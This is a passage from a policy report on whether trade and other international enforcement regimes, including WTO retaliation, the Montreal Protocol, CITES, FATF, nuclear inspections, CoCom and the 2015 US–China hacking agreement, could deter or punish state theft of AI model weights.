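The winning government can largely choose which benefits to withdraw, up to the permitted amount, because arbitrators may not examine the nature of those benefits. It can therefore put very high tariffs on a few products whose makers have influence over the losing government, in the hope that those makers will lobby for compliance.

### Suspending intellectual property instead of raising tariffs

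Tariffs give a small country little leverage, because its market matters little to a large exporter. The Understanding therefore permits cross-retaliation, in which the winning complainant suspends obligations in a different field from the one where the breach occurred. The complainant must first consider retaliating in the same sector, then in other sectors under the same agreement. It may retaliate under another agreement only if those options are not practicable or effective and the circumstances are serious enough.

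In practice, cross-retaliation has meant permission to suspend intellectual property rights. A country that wins a dispute about bananas might let its companies copy the loser's films or software without paying. This can save its consumers money, and it hurts industries in the losing country that lobby well. But other WTO members still have to protect the same rights, so the copies cannot be sold lawfully abroad. The country may also frighten off foreign investors, and it is hard to calculate when the copying has reached the authorised amount.

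The negotiators of TRIPS had expected the link between trade and intellectual property to work the other way. Abbott (2025) recalls in *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World* that industry lobbyists liked the WTO because developing countries would hesitate to break intellectual property rules if doing so could hurt their exports of farm goods and raw materials.

Trade secrets count as a sector of their own, so a government that won a case about stolen weights under Article 39 would first have to consider suspending protection for the offender's trade secrets, and then for its patents, trademarks and other intellectual property. It could ask to raise tariffs only after explaining why these steps would not work. That might be difficult against China, because Chinese companies own many patents abroad and arbitrators could decide that suspending protection for those patents was practicable.

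### Ecuador and the bananas

In the 1990s the EU gave bananas from former European colonies better access to its market than it gave bananas from Latin America. Ecuador, the United States and three other countries complained, and won in 1997. The EU changed its rules, but a panel found the new ones unlawful too.

The United States retaliated first, imposing duties of 100 per cent in 1999 on European goods worth $191.4 million a year. In 2000 arbitrators allowed Ecuador to withdraw benefits worth $201.6 million a year, the first authorisation of cross-retaliation. Ecuador could raise tariffs on European consumer goods and cover any shortfall by suspending obligations on wholesale services and some intellectual property, including rights in sound recordings and industrial designs.

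Van den Bossche notes that Ecuador never used this permission. In 2001 the EU reached agreements with Ecuador and the United States, and the United States lifted its duties. The EU promised to move to a tariff-only system, but more litigation followed and it lost again. In 2009 it agreed to lower its tariff on Latin American bananas in stages from €176 to €114 a tonne. Ecuador therefore got better access after more than a decade. It is hard to say how much its threat contributed, because the American duties were hurting European exporters at the same time.

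### Antigua and online gambling

Antigua and Barbuda complained to the WTO in 2003 that the United States was shutting out its internet betting companies. It won because the United States had promised to open its market to foreign gambling services and US law let some domestic companies take remote bets on horse races.

Antigua then asked to impose $3.4 billion a year in retaliation, while the United States put the figure at $500,000. IP-Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014) reports that in December 2007 arbitrators set it at $21 million and allowed Antigua to suspend obligations under TRIPS. Most of the gap between Antigua's figure and the arbitrators' came from different assumptions about how the United States would have complied. Antigua assumed it would have opened its whole market for online gambling, while two of the three arbitrators thought it would have opened only betting on horse races.

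Arbitrators valuing the theft of model weights would similarly have to assume how much the developer would have sold if the thief had never had the model. If the developer did no business in the thief's country and lost no customers elsewhere, the lost trade might be small even if the model had cost billions of dollars to build.

Antigua received formal authorisation to retaliate in January 2013 but had not used it by June 2014 (IP-Watch). The United States had warned that what it called government-authorised piracy would damage the chances of a settlement and discourage foreign investment in Antigua. In 2018 Prime Minister Gaston Browne told the United Nations that the WTO could not enforce its rulings and that the American economy was 20,000 times larger than Antigua's (WIC News, *Browne*, 2018). By January 2025 his government believed that a settlement might take "another generation" (Jamaica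 Observer, *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute*, 2025).

### Brazil and cotton

In 2002 Brazil complained about American subsidies to cotton growers and about government guarantees for loans to foreign buyers of American crops. It won, and won again when the United States made only partial changes. In 2009 arbitrators authorised retaliation of $147.3 million a year for the subsidies to growers, plus an amount for the loan guarantees that would vary with their use. Brazil put the total for 2010 at $829 million. It could suspend its intellectual property and services obligations for any amount above a threshold based on its imports from the United States.

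Brazil prepared to retaliate against both American goods and intellectual property. In early 2010 its government adopted a legal instrument for suspending foreign intellectual property rights. In March it published a list of about 100 American products that would face higher tariffs from 7 April, and then a list of possible measures against patents, copyrights and trademarks.

Days before Brazil's tariffs were due, the United States offered to alter its loan guarantees and to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers until Congress passed a new farm law. The payments stopped in 2013, and Brazil began preparing to retaliate again. In October 2014 the United States paid a final $300 million and Brazil dropped the case. American growers kept most of their subsidies over those four years, so the United States had in effect paid Brazil to let the subsidies continue.

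### Why Brazil gained more than Antigua

Brazil's claim for 2010 was about 40 times the $21 million a year that Antigua could withdraw. American exporters sold enough in Brazil to care about losing some of those sales, and they could see from the tariff list exactly which products would be affected and when. Antigua had no comparable list, and its economy depended heavily on American tourists and investors, so retaliating would have risked far more than it could recover.

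The concession was also easier for Washington to make in the cotton case, because it could pay Brazilian farmers from an existing agricultural budget without repealing anything. Satisfying Antigua would have meant relaxing gambling laws that many voters and state governments supported.

Van den Bossche believes that the threat to suspend intellectual property rights had a significant impact on the cotton dispute. This is plausible, since American drug, software and film companies took the threat seriously. But more than two-thirds of Brazil's planned retaliation for 2010 was on goods, and the tariffs were due to take effect first. Brazil's experience therefore doesn't prove that cross-retaliation would have been enough without the tariffs.

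A government whose AI secrets had been stolen would probably have more leverage than Antigua, because the United States, the EU and Japan all have markets that exporters want. But the state that stole them could be just as large, and it would value the stolen capability more than Washington valued cotton subsidies.

### Do governments obey rulings or threats?

*Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China* cites evidence that the system gets losing governments to comply in most cases. According to Van den Bossche, members had retaliated in only four cases by 2020, although they had received permission in considerably more. Most compliance therefore happened without retaliation.

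Governments may comply with rulings because they value the system, want to win their own cases and find a ruling useful against opponents at home. The history of the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, gives this some support. A losing government could veto the report against it, but Wolters Kluwer's *TRIPS in Dispute* counts 96 adopted reports out of 136 between 1948 and 1995. GATT members authorised retaliation only once in that period, for the Netherlands against the United States in 1952, and the Dutch never used it.

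Another explanation is that the threat works without being carried out. In *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (2004), which covers disputes that began between 1973 and 1998, the economist Chad Bown found that defending governments opened their markets more when the complainant bought a larger share of their exports and could therefore hurt them more by closing its own market. Many of these disputes took place under the GATT, when formal retaliation was extremely rare, so the pressure he measured may have come from trade dependence in general.

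Bown and the lawyer Joost Pauwelyn later edited *The Law, Economics and Politics of Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement* (2010), whose contributors disagree about what retaliation is for and how much it matters. Pauwelyn points out in his chapter that arbitrators often describe the purpose as inducing compliance, but calculate amounts that only restore the balance of trade benefits. Hunter Nottage argues in the same book that critics exaggerate the disadvantage of small countries, because losing governments comply in most cases, whoever brought them. His argument is reasonable for ordinary disputes, but it is weaker when the losing government badly wants to continue the disputed conduct, which is when the threat of retaliation is needed.

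Retaliation has had mixed results when governments have used it. In 2004 the EU began imposing duties on American goods over a tax break for exporters. It had permission to withdraw trade concessions worth $4 billion a year, but it started with duties of only 5 per cent and raised them by one percentage point each month. Congress repealed the tax break that October, although the duties cost far less than the tax break was worth. The United States and Canada put duties on European goods in 1999 because the EU banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU kept the ban, a food safety rule that its consumers strongly supported, and eventually settled by letting in more hormone-free beef. A government that regarded frontier AI as essential to its security would probably behave more like the EU did over beef.

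Low authorised amounts also weaken large complainants. In 2000 a panel found that American copyright law wrongly let many bars and shops play music without paying royalties. Arbitrators valued the EU's loss at only about €1.2 million a year. The United States paid $3.3 million to cover three years of that loss but has never changed the law. In June 2026 it was still filing regular status reports and the EU was still asking for a resolution, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026).

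Wolters Kluwer counts only one trade-secrets case among the 45 WTO complaints that cited TRIPS in its first 30 years of litigation, and only 17 of the 45 led to decisions. Fukunaga (2008), in *Enforcing TRIPS*, argued that governments avoided WTO dispute settlement partly because it handles disputes over a law's wording better than disputes over how officials apply the law. Espionage has even less to do with a law's wording, since a government can have an excellent trade-secrets law and steal anyway.

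### What still works in 2026

The enforcement procedure depends on an appeal court, the Appellate Body, that can no longer hear cases. It should have seven members, and new appointments need the agreement of every WTO member. The United States has blocked them, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case. It argues that the judges invented obligations that governments never accepted. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

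Panels still hear disputes, but a losing government can block the ruling by appealing. Members cannot adopt a panel report until the appeal is over, and the appeals court has no judges to decide it. Without an adopted report, there is no reasonable period for compliance and no authorised retaliation. Diplomats call this appealing "into the void". At the same meeting, members considered Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs, which Washington had imposed under its own trade law. Even if the panel rules for Brazil, the United States can block the report's adoption by appealing.

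Some members have built a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They have agreed to send appeals in disputes with one another to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten, and to accept the result. The Understanding's normal rules on compliance and retaliation apply to these awards. *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 members and 60.4 per cent of world trade. China, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Brazil take part, but the United States does not.

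The United States, which has the leading AI companies, is therefore outside the part of the system that can still produce enforceable rulings. The EU or Japan could pursue a case against China over a stolen model through panel, appeal and retaliation. If the United States brought the same case, China could block it by appealing, just as the United States can block cases against itself.

Abbott thinks the WTO's problem is more fundamental than a missing court. He argues that powerful economies would never have let a small group of trade experts control their key interests, and that governments now treat the WTO as "largely an afterthought". The rich countries' recent tariffs outside WTO procedures support his view. But the growth of the MPIA suggests that most other large traders still want binding rulings, at least for disputes among themselves.

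### How China responded to the patent award

In July 2025, arbitrators ruled that China had breached TRIPS when its courts used anti-suit injunctions to stop patent owners from suing abroad. China's response is the most recent test of an intellectual property ruling against a major power. China later told the WTO that it had withdrawn the policy, citing a notice that its Supreme People's Court issued on 23 September 2025. The EU had not asked for permission to retaliate, so any change came from the ruling or the prospect of retaliation.

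The European Commission called the award an important win for patent owners and promised to keep monitoring China because the policy had never been written down (statement reproduced in EU Reporter, *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal*, 2026). Preiss (2026) reported in *China withdraws SEP injunction policy after WTO ruling in EU dispute* that Brussels still regarded compliance as unclear.

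The court's notice withdrew the policy only "to the extent that it ever existed", as ip fray's *China withdrew antisuit policy ‘to the extent that it ever existed’* (2026) points out, and so never admitted that there was one. China IPR's *China’s ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026), a specialist blog post, described implementation as partial. It reported that in April 2026 ordinary searches of the court's websites did not turn up the notice, and that official materials still celebrated earlier injunctions. However, it identified no new Chinese injunctions of this kind since the award, and considered the withdrawal meaningful if taken at face value.

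The absence of new injunctions is encouraging but weak evidence that the ruling changed China's conduct. The five that the EU cited all dated from 2020, so Chinese courts may have largely abandoned the practice before China lost the case. China also gave up little by stopping, because it may be able to protect its manufacturers in other ways. The EU is challenging one of these, the power of Chinese courts to set worldwide royalty rates without both sides' consent, in a second case, for which the WTO established a panel in March 2026. China IPR suggests that the Chinese judiciary may want to keep the option of issuing injunctions, since European and British courts have begun issuing similar orders against one another.

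The EU can check whether China keeps its promise on patents. If a Chinese court issues another injunction, the patent owner will receive it and can complain to the EU the same day. A promise to stop stealing model weights would be much harder to monitor, because a victim might not learn of the next theft for years.

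## Which other international regimes have enforced their rules, and why did others fail?

Governments have enforced shared rules on one another in several fields where no court could compel compliance. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, CITES regulates the wildlife trade, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering, and international inspectors check nuclear programmes. During the Cold War, Western governments also kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through an informal group called CoCom. The response to a breach of CoCom's rules in the 1980s is the closest precedent for punishing companies that transfer strategic technology.

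| Regime | What counts as a breach | How others find out | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Staying outside the treaty without meeting its limits | A public list of members | Members stop trading in the chemicals and some products containing them |
| CITES | Weak laws, missing reports or an inadequate plan against illegal trade | Trade records and reviews | Members suspend trade in listed species |
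| FATF | Weak laws or poor enforcement against money laundering and terrorist financing | Reviews by officials from other countries | Public listing, which makes banks and investors wary |
| Nuclear safeguards | Undeclared nuclear material or activities | Inspections, satellites and intelligence | Referral to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions |
| CoCom | Selling restricted technology to the Soviet bloc | Export licensing, intelligence and informants | Penalties under each country's own laws |

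### Ozone and the threat to Korean electronics

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories. A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and taken business from countries that stopped. Members therefore banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). They also agreed to ban imports of refrigerators, air conditioners and other listed products containing the chemicals. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

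South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the best example of a country that the bans helped to persuade. It made 36 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the cost of adapting to exceed any aid it would receive. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs, even if the finished goods contained none.

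A year later the members dropped the idea of banning such goods, after their technical panel found that detecting traces of the chemicals would be very expensive, and impossible for some products, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. South Korea had therefore responded partly to a threat that members could not have carried out. Goods designed with a stolen AI model would raise the same difficulty, since a customs officer cannot tell from a drug or a machine part which model helped design it.

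The bans alone did not bring in most developing countries. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before 1990, and India and China made clear they wanted money first. Members set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover those two countries. Once India and China joined, non-members had fewer countries left to trade with, so the bans put more pressure on them. By 1997 the treaty had 163 members. The OECD thinks it impossible to separate the effect of the bans from that of the money.

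American industry also wanted the treaty to succeed. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) explains that DuPont and other manufacturers supported international limits because they expected strict rules at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. Companies that developed substitutes could also sell them worldwide. A government that steals an AI model may have no substitute, because the countries with the best models may refuse to sell it access.

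Members that missed their targets got help before punishment. In 1995 Russia warned that it would probably break the rules the following year. The other members limited where it could export the chemicals and recommended that its aid depend on whether it answered questions about its reports, according to UNEP's *Decision VII/18*. Ten donor countries later committed $19 million to closing its CFC factories, on top of $10 million from an international environmental fund, as edie reported in *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Russia still missed its targets for 1999 and 2000, but it stopped producing CFCs on 20 December 2000, according to UNEP's *Decision XIII/17*.

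Secret production was a harder problem. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had unexpectedly risen, and measurements in South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China. Emissions from the region had returned to their earlier level by 2019, perhaps because the reports prompted the Chinese government and industry to act. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol* says that two independent monitoring networks detected the global fall in emissions. Foreign scientists could find the breach without China's permission because CFC-11 drifts across borders, but they have no comparable way to detect a copied file.

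Governments have also written ozone commitments into regional trade agreements. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, found that countries used more ozone-depleting chemicals, relative to their limits, after signing regional trade agreements, but that clauses on ozone offset the increase, whether or not a government could enforce them through the agreement's dispute procedure. But most of the countries were already within their limits, so the finding may not apply to a government determined to cheat.

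### Suspending the wildlife trade

CITES covers more than 40,000 species of animals and plants. Its members must outlaw trade that breaks the convention, issue permits for legal trade and report their trade each year. Committees use the reports to identify species under pressure and may ask a government to set quotas or study the population. If a government persistently fails to comply, the Standing Committee can recommend that all members suspend trade with it in one or more listed species. The suspension takes effect immediately and lasts until the country satisfies the committee, according to CITES.

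Mexico was under a CITES trade suspension for 17 days in 2023. It had promised a plan to stop illegal fishing for totoaba, a large fish whose swim bladder sells for high prices in China. The nets used to catch totoaba also kill the vaquita, a porpoise close to extinction. The CITES secretariat found the plan inadequate, and on 27 March members suspended commercial trade with Mexico in all listed species. The secretariat then worked with Mexico on a version with clear deadlines, and on 13 April it withdrew the recommendation to suspend trade (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Commercial Trade in CITES Species with Mexico Resumes* describes the changes).

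The penalty quickly led Mexico to write a better plan, but the fishing was harder to change. National Geographic reported that observers had counted 117 boats in a supposedly closed area on one day in autumn 2021, and 30 vessels with nets on a day in February 2023. Trade resumed because Mexico had written an acceptable plan, before anyone could know whether the plan would keep the boats out. A government accused of stealing AI models could probably satisfy a similar committee by publishing a policy against theft.

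Voigt, a law professor, and Scanlon, a former head of CITES, counted 31 trade suspensions in force around 2023, all against developing countries. They think the threat of suspension and the damage to reputation made countries comply much faster than they otherwise would have. But they say suspensions have been used inconsistently, and nearly half of the members still lacked laws that fully met the convention's requirements.

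Richer countries have occasionally faced sanctions too. The Standing Committee recommended sanctions against Italy in the early 1990s and lifted them in 1993, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard (1993)). In the same period it criticised China and Taiwan over trade in rhinoceros horn and tiger parts. The United States then banned wildlife imports from Taiwan in 1994, but not from China, a much larger trading partner.

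CITES can stop legal trade more easily than smuggling, because smugglers do not apply for permits. Oxford Martin School's *Wildlife Trade researchers urge reforms to global regulations as CITES turns 50* reports evidence of illegal trade in thousands of listed species, involving at least 162 countries. The researchers conclude that CITES is not deterring this trade in many parts of the world.

### How a list of names can move money

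The G7 group of rich countries founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. FATF has no treaty and cannot fine anyone. Officials from other countries review each government's laws against money laundering and terrorist financing and check whether those laws work in practice. A country with serious weaknesses may go on the grey list. It then agrees to fix them by set deadlines, and FATF monitors its progress. Countries with the most serious weaknesses go on the black list. FATF tells its members to apply stricter checks to dealings with these countries and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures such as limits on financial business.

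Some banks and investors reduce their business with countries on FATF's grey list, even though the list does not require banks to stop doing business with anyone. They do so because extra checks cost money and a bank that handles criminal funds may face a large fine at home. FATF supplies the information, and private companies impose most of the financial losses on listed countries, so governments rarely have to persuade their voters to accept a tariff or a shortage.

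Kida and Paetzold, in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki, in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), found that the number of international bank payments grey-listed countries received fell by up to 10 per cent, but the number they sent did not change.

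Both findings suggest that listing hurts, but the size of the effect is uncertain. FATF is more likely to list countries with weak banks or political trouble, and investors may leave those countries for the same reasons. The researchers tried to allow for this with statistical controls, but these cannot capture everything investors know.

Listing also appears to change laws. Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing in line with FATF's standards more quickly. The effect was stronger in countries more closely tied to international finance, which supports the view that the pressure came from banks and investors.

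FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in June 2018. Over the next four years Pakistan's parliament passed laws on money laundering and terrorist financing, and in 2020 a court convicted the militant leader Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism. Pakistani authorities had detained and released him several times before. FATF removed the country from the list in October 2022. Pakistan needed foreign loans throughout this period, including from the International Monetary Fund, so it had a strong reason to reassure lenders.

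The system has done less against countries that have little finance to lose or are large enough to have allies among the members. FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea since 2011, but these have not stopped North Korea's illicit finance. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but did not place it on either list. FATF decides by consensus, and some members wanted to keep doing business with Russia.

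### Nuclear inspections in North Korea and Iran

Countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The agency cannot punish countries itself, but its board can report them to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise military action (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

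In 1992 North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, but samples taken by International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors suggested that it had produced more. When the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in 1993. The council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions, partly because China opposed them.

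The United States negotiated a freeze of North Korea's plutonium programme in 1994 in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of having a separate uranium programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first broad sanctions only after the test. Inspectors had found the first warning signs in 1992, so the main failure was in the response. North Korea also had little foreign trade to protect, and its government thought the bomb essential to its survival.

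Iran had more to lose. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work, and inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. Years of UN sanctions and negotiations followed. The United States and the EU added their own sanctions, which cut Iran's oil sales and access to international banking. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept much closer inspection in exchange for sanctions relief.

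The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA's reports showed Iran complying. Iran kept to the deal's limits at first but began to exceed them as the sanctions tightened. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September. Iran's experience suggests that pressure can produce an agreement when many countries apply it, but that the target must believe the penalties will end if it complies.

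The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly continued a large programme until defectors exposed it. Wasil and colleagues say the programme went undetected because the treaty lacked verification and relied too much on what governments reported about themselves. The United States later rejected a proposed inspection system, partly because inspectors might learn companies' confidential information. AI developers could raise the same objection to inspections meant to protect their own secrets.

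### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the Soviet submarines

CoCom was a committee of Western countries and Japan that agreed on which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. It had no founding treaty and no penalties of its own, so each government enforced these restrictions through national export law.

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape ship propellers very precisely. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the control systems. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad. The companies had obtained export licences by describing the equipment as simpler models that CoCom allowed.

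In late 1985 Hitori Kumagai, a former employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the sale, reported it to CoCom. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denials. The US government kept pressing, and Japanese police arrested two Toshiba Machine executives in May 1987. American officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, which were harder to track. Critics replied that Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and that an American spy ring had also helped the Soviet navy.

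Japan's penalties were modest. A court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and gave the two executives suspended prison sentences. The government barred the company from exporting to communist countries for a year. The threat from the United States was much larger, because Toshiba sold televisions, computers and chips to American customers. On 30 June 1987 the US Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group. The parent company's chairman and president resigned the next day, although nobody had shown that they knew about the sale.

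American manufacturers that relied on Toshiba's components lobbied against the Senate's version. The law that Congress passed in 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years. It barred their parent companies only from US government contracts, with exceptions for spare parts and essential military supplies. Even so, the affair led Japan to raise the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports and hire more people to check licences, and led Norway to tighten its controls.

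The episode is good evidence that a threat to a large export market can make companies and their governments take controls seriously. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, because nobody knows how many later sales the penalties prevented. The United States also punished only the sellers and took nothing from the Soviet Union, which gained most and kept the machines.

### What the successes shared, and what AI theft lacks

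Pressure worked best when outsiders could see the breach and punish it with little harm to themselves, when many countries took part, and when the offender had something valuable to lose.

FATF and CITES make breaches easier to detect by judging governments largely on their laws, institutions and plans, so they don't have to trace every laundered dollar or smuggled tusk. A similar rule for AI secrets would put pressure on governments that tolerate theft, but not on a government that has good laws and steals anyway.

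Hidden breaches often came to light because someone talked. An exile group exposed Iran, defectors exposed the Soviet weapons programme, and a former trading-company employee exposed Toshiba Machine. The theft of model weights could come to light the same way, especially if an intelligence service gives the weights to a company. Engineers and managers would then work with the model, and one of them might leave or complain, though they might not know where the model came from.

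Inspectors would struggle to find a stolen model without the suspected government's help. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that one state cannot reliably learn the details of another's computing from outside. Satellites can show a data centre under construction, but not which model it runs. Harack and colleagues think cooperative checks on data centres could become practical after a few years of serious work. But each government would have to allow special equipment into its facilities, and a government using stolen weights has an obvious reason to refuse.

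What enforcement costs the enforcer depends on the penalty. Countries that were already giving up CFCs lost little by refusing to buy them from non-members, and most countries earn little from trade in protected wildlife. Congress was much less willing to cut off Toshiba's components once American manufacturers complained. A broad tariff on a major economy in response to AI theft would meet similar resistance in the victim's own country. Excluding one company that uses a stolen model would be cheaper but would put less pressure on that company's government.

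Many countries would have to take part for exclusion to hurt a large economy. Countries shared an interest in protecting the ozone layer, and banks everywhere want to avoid fines for handling criminal money, but most countries have no leading AI company to protect. Their businesses might benefit from cheaper services based on a stolen model, provided nobody could prove its origin. The United States and a few allies could still do some damage by acting together, because they control much of the supply of advanced chips and several large markets.

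Whether an offender has enough to lose depends on what it gains from the breach. South Korea valued its electronics exports more than cheap CFCs, but North Korea was willing to risk its trade for a bomb. A state considering stealing model weights could have as much foreign trade as South Korea and still want the model badly, especially if it saw AI as decisive for its security. Companies are easier to threaten when they sell abroad, as Toshiba did, but many of those that could use a stolen model may sell mainly at home.

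The comparison is weakest after a breach has happened. South Korea escaped the penalty by joining the treaty, Mexico by rewriting its plan and Pakistan by passing new laws. Inspectors watched Iran ship most of its enriched uranium abroad. But a government cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a stolen model, so a penalty tied to deletion gives it no reason to cooperate. If the penalty ends after a fixed period, as the American bans on Toshiba and Kongsberg did, the government can decide that the model is worth the penalty.

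## Did the 2015 US–China agreement reduce commercial hacking?

In September 2015 the American and Chinese presidents promised that their governments would not hack companies to help their own firms compete. Barack Obama had been threatening sanctions, so the agreement is the closest thing to a direct test of whether outside pressure can reduce state theft of commercial secrets. Detected intrusions from China fell steeply around that time, but the decline began more than a year before the promise, and by the end of 2018 the United States was accusing China of breaking it.

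### From private warnings to criminal charges

American officials first complained in private. In 2012, two of them confronted their counterparts in Beijing with proof that the Chinese military was hacking American companies, according to Keitner in *Attribution by Indictment*. The dispute became public in February 2013, when the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1. Fidler wrote that year that Mandiant had linked the group to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in Shanghai and to spying on nearly 150 companies in 20 industries.

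China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and unprofessional. Obama planned to raise the subject with Xi Jinping at a summit in June 2013, but Edward Snowden's leaks about American hacking drew attention away from China's. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by FireEye, the security company that had since bought Mandiant, concluded that the leaks complicated any leverage Washington had.

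In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of the Chinese military's Unit 61398, its first criminal case against known state hackers. Each faced 31 counts over intrusions at five companies and a trade union between 2006 and 2014, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*. Prosecutors said one officer stole pipe designs for nuclear plants from Westinghouse while the company was building four plants in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. Another allegedly took files on the solar manufacturer SolarWorld's costs, production and legal advice during a trade dispute with Chinese competitors.

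Prosecutors also alleged that Unit 61398 had assigned an officer to do programming for a state-owned steel company, including work on a secret database of intelligence on American and other producers. If true, this was the link between military hackers and a commercial beneficiary that Malawer thought would be hardest to trace in a WTO case.

Anderson argued in *Combating State-Sponsored Cyber Espionage* (2014), his remarks for the FBI on the day of the announcement, that diplomacy and public exposure had failed to curb the thefts. China replied that the United States had "deliberately fabricated" the facts and stole on a large scale itself, and it stopped taking part in a joint working group on cyber issues. The five officers stayed in China, out of reach of American police.

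Su Bin, who ran a Chinese aviation technology company, was easier to reach, and Canadian authorities arrested him in June 2014 at the request of the United States. He had told Chinese military hackers which files about the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter to steal. He later pleaded guilty, and a US court sentenced him to 46 months in prison. *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020) cites later accounts that Chinese officials took his arrest even more seriously than the charges against the five officers. But the hackers wanted data on military aircraft, which a promise that covered only commercial spying might not have protected.

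### The threat of sanctions

On 1 April 2015, Obama signed an executive order that allowed the US government to freeze the property of people and companies behind serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. Charges against an officer in Shanghai did little harm to the Chinese government, but sanctions could hurt a Chinese company that used the stolen information and did business abroad.

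In late August, four weeks before Xi was due in Washington, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. He also told business leaders that the United States was preparing measures that would put "significant strains" on the relationship if China did not resolve the problem. Sanctions on the eve of a state visit would have embarrassed Xi, and that may have mattered more than the money at stake.

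### What the two presidents promised

On 25 September, the two governments announced that neither would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies or industries a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015). The promise expressly covered trade secrets and other confidential business data. Both governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking investigations in good time. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review those answers, with a hotline for disagreements.

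The main promise is limited in three ways. It covers only hacking, so it leaves out an employee whom a government recruits to carry files out of the building. It covers only theft meant to help companies, so it leaves out spying for national security. And it covers only what a government does or knowingly supports, so a government that tolerates private thieves does not break it. Obama accepted this last limit. He said he understood that Xi could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and asked instead that China take private hacking seriously and help to enforce the law.

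The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) contains a broader statement. In a passage on the technology trade, the two countries agree that no state should carry out or knowingly support "misappropriation of intellectual property" to benefit its own companies. The statement does not mention hacking, so it would also cover theft by recruited employees. But it is weaker than a promise by the two governments about their own conduct, because it describes how states in general should behave.

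The agreement set no penalty for violations and appointed nobody to inspect either country or decide whether it had cheated. The twice-yearly meetings were meant to review how well each side answered requests for help, which is easier to check than whether an intelligence service has stopped stealing.

Obama kept sanctions in reserve. He told reporters that the question was whether "words [are] followed by actions", and that he would use sanctions for past or future hacking, according to the transcript in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015).

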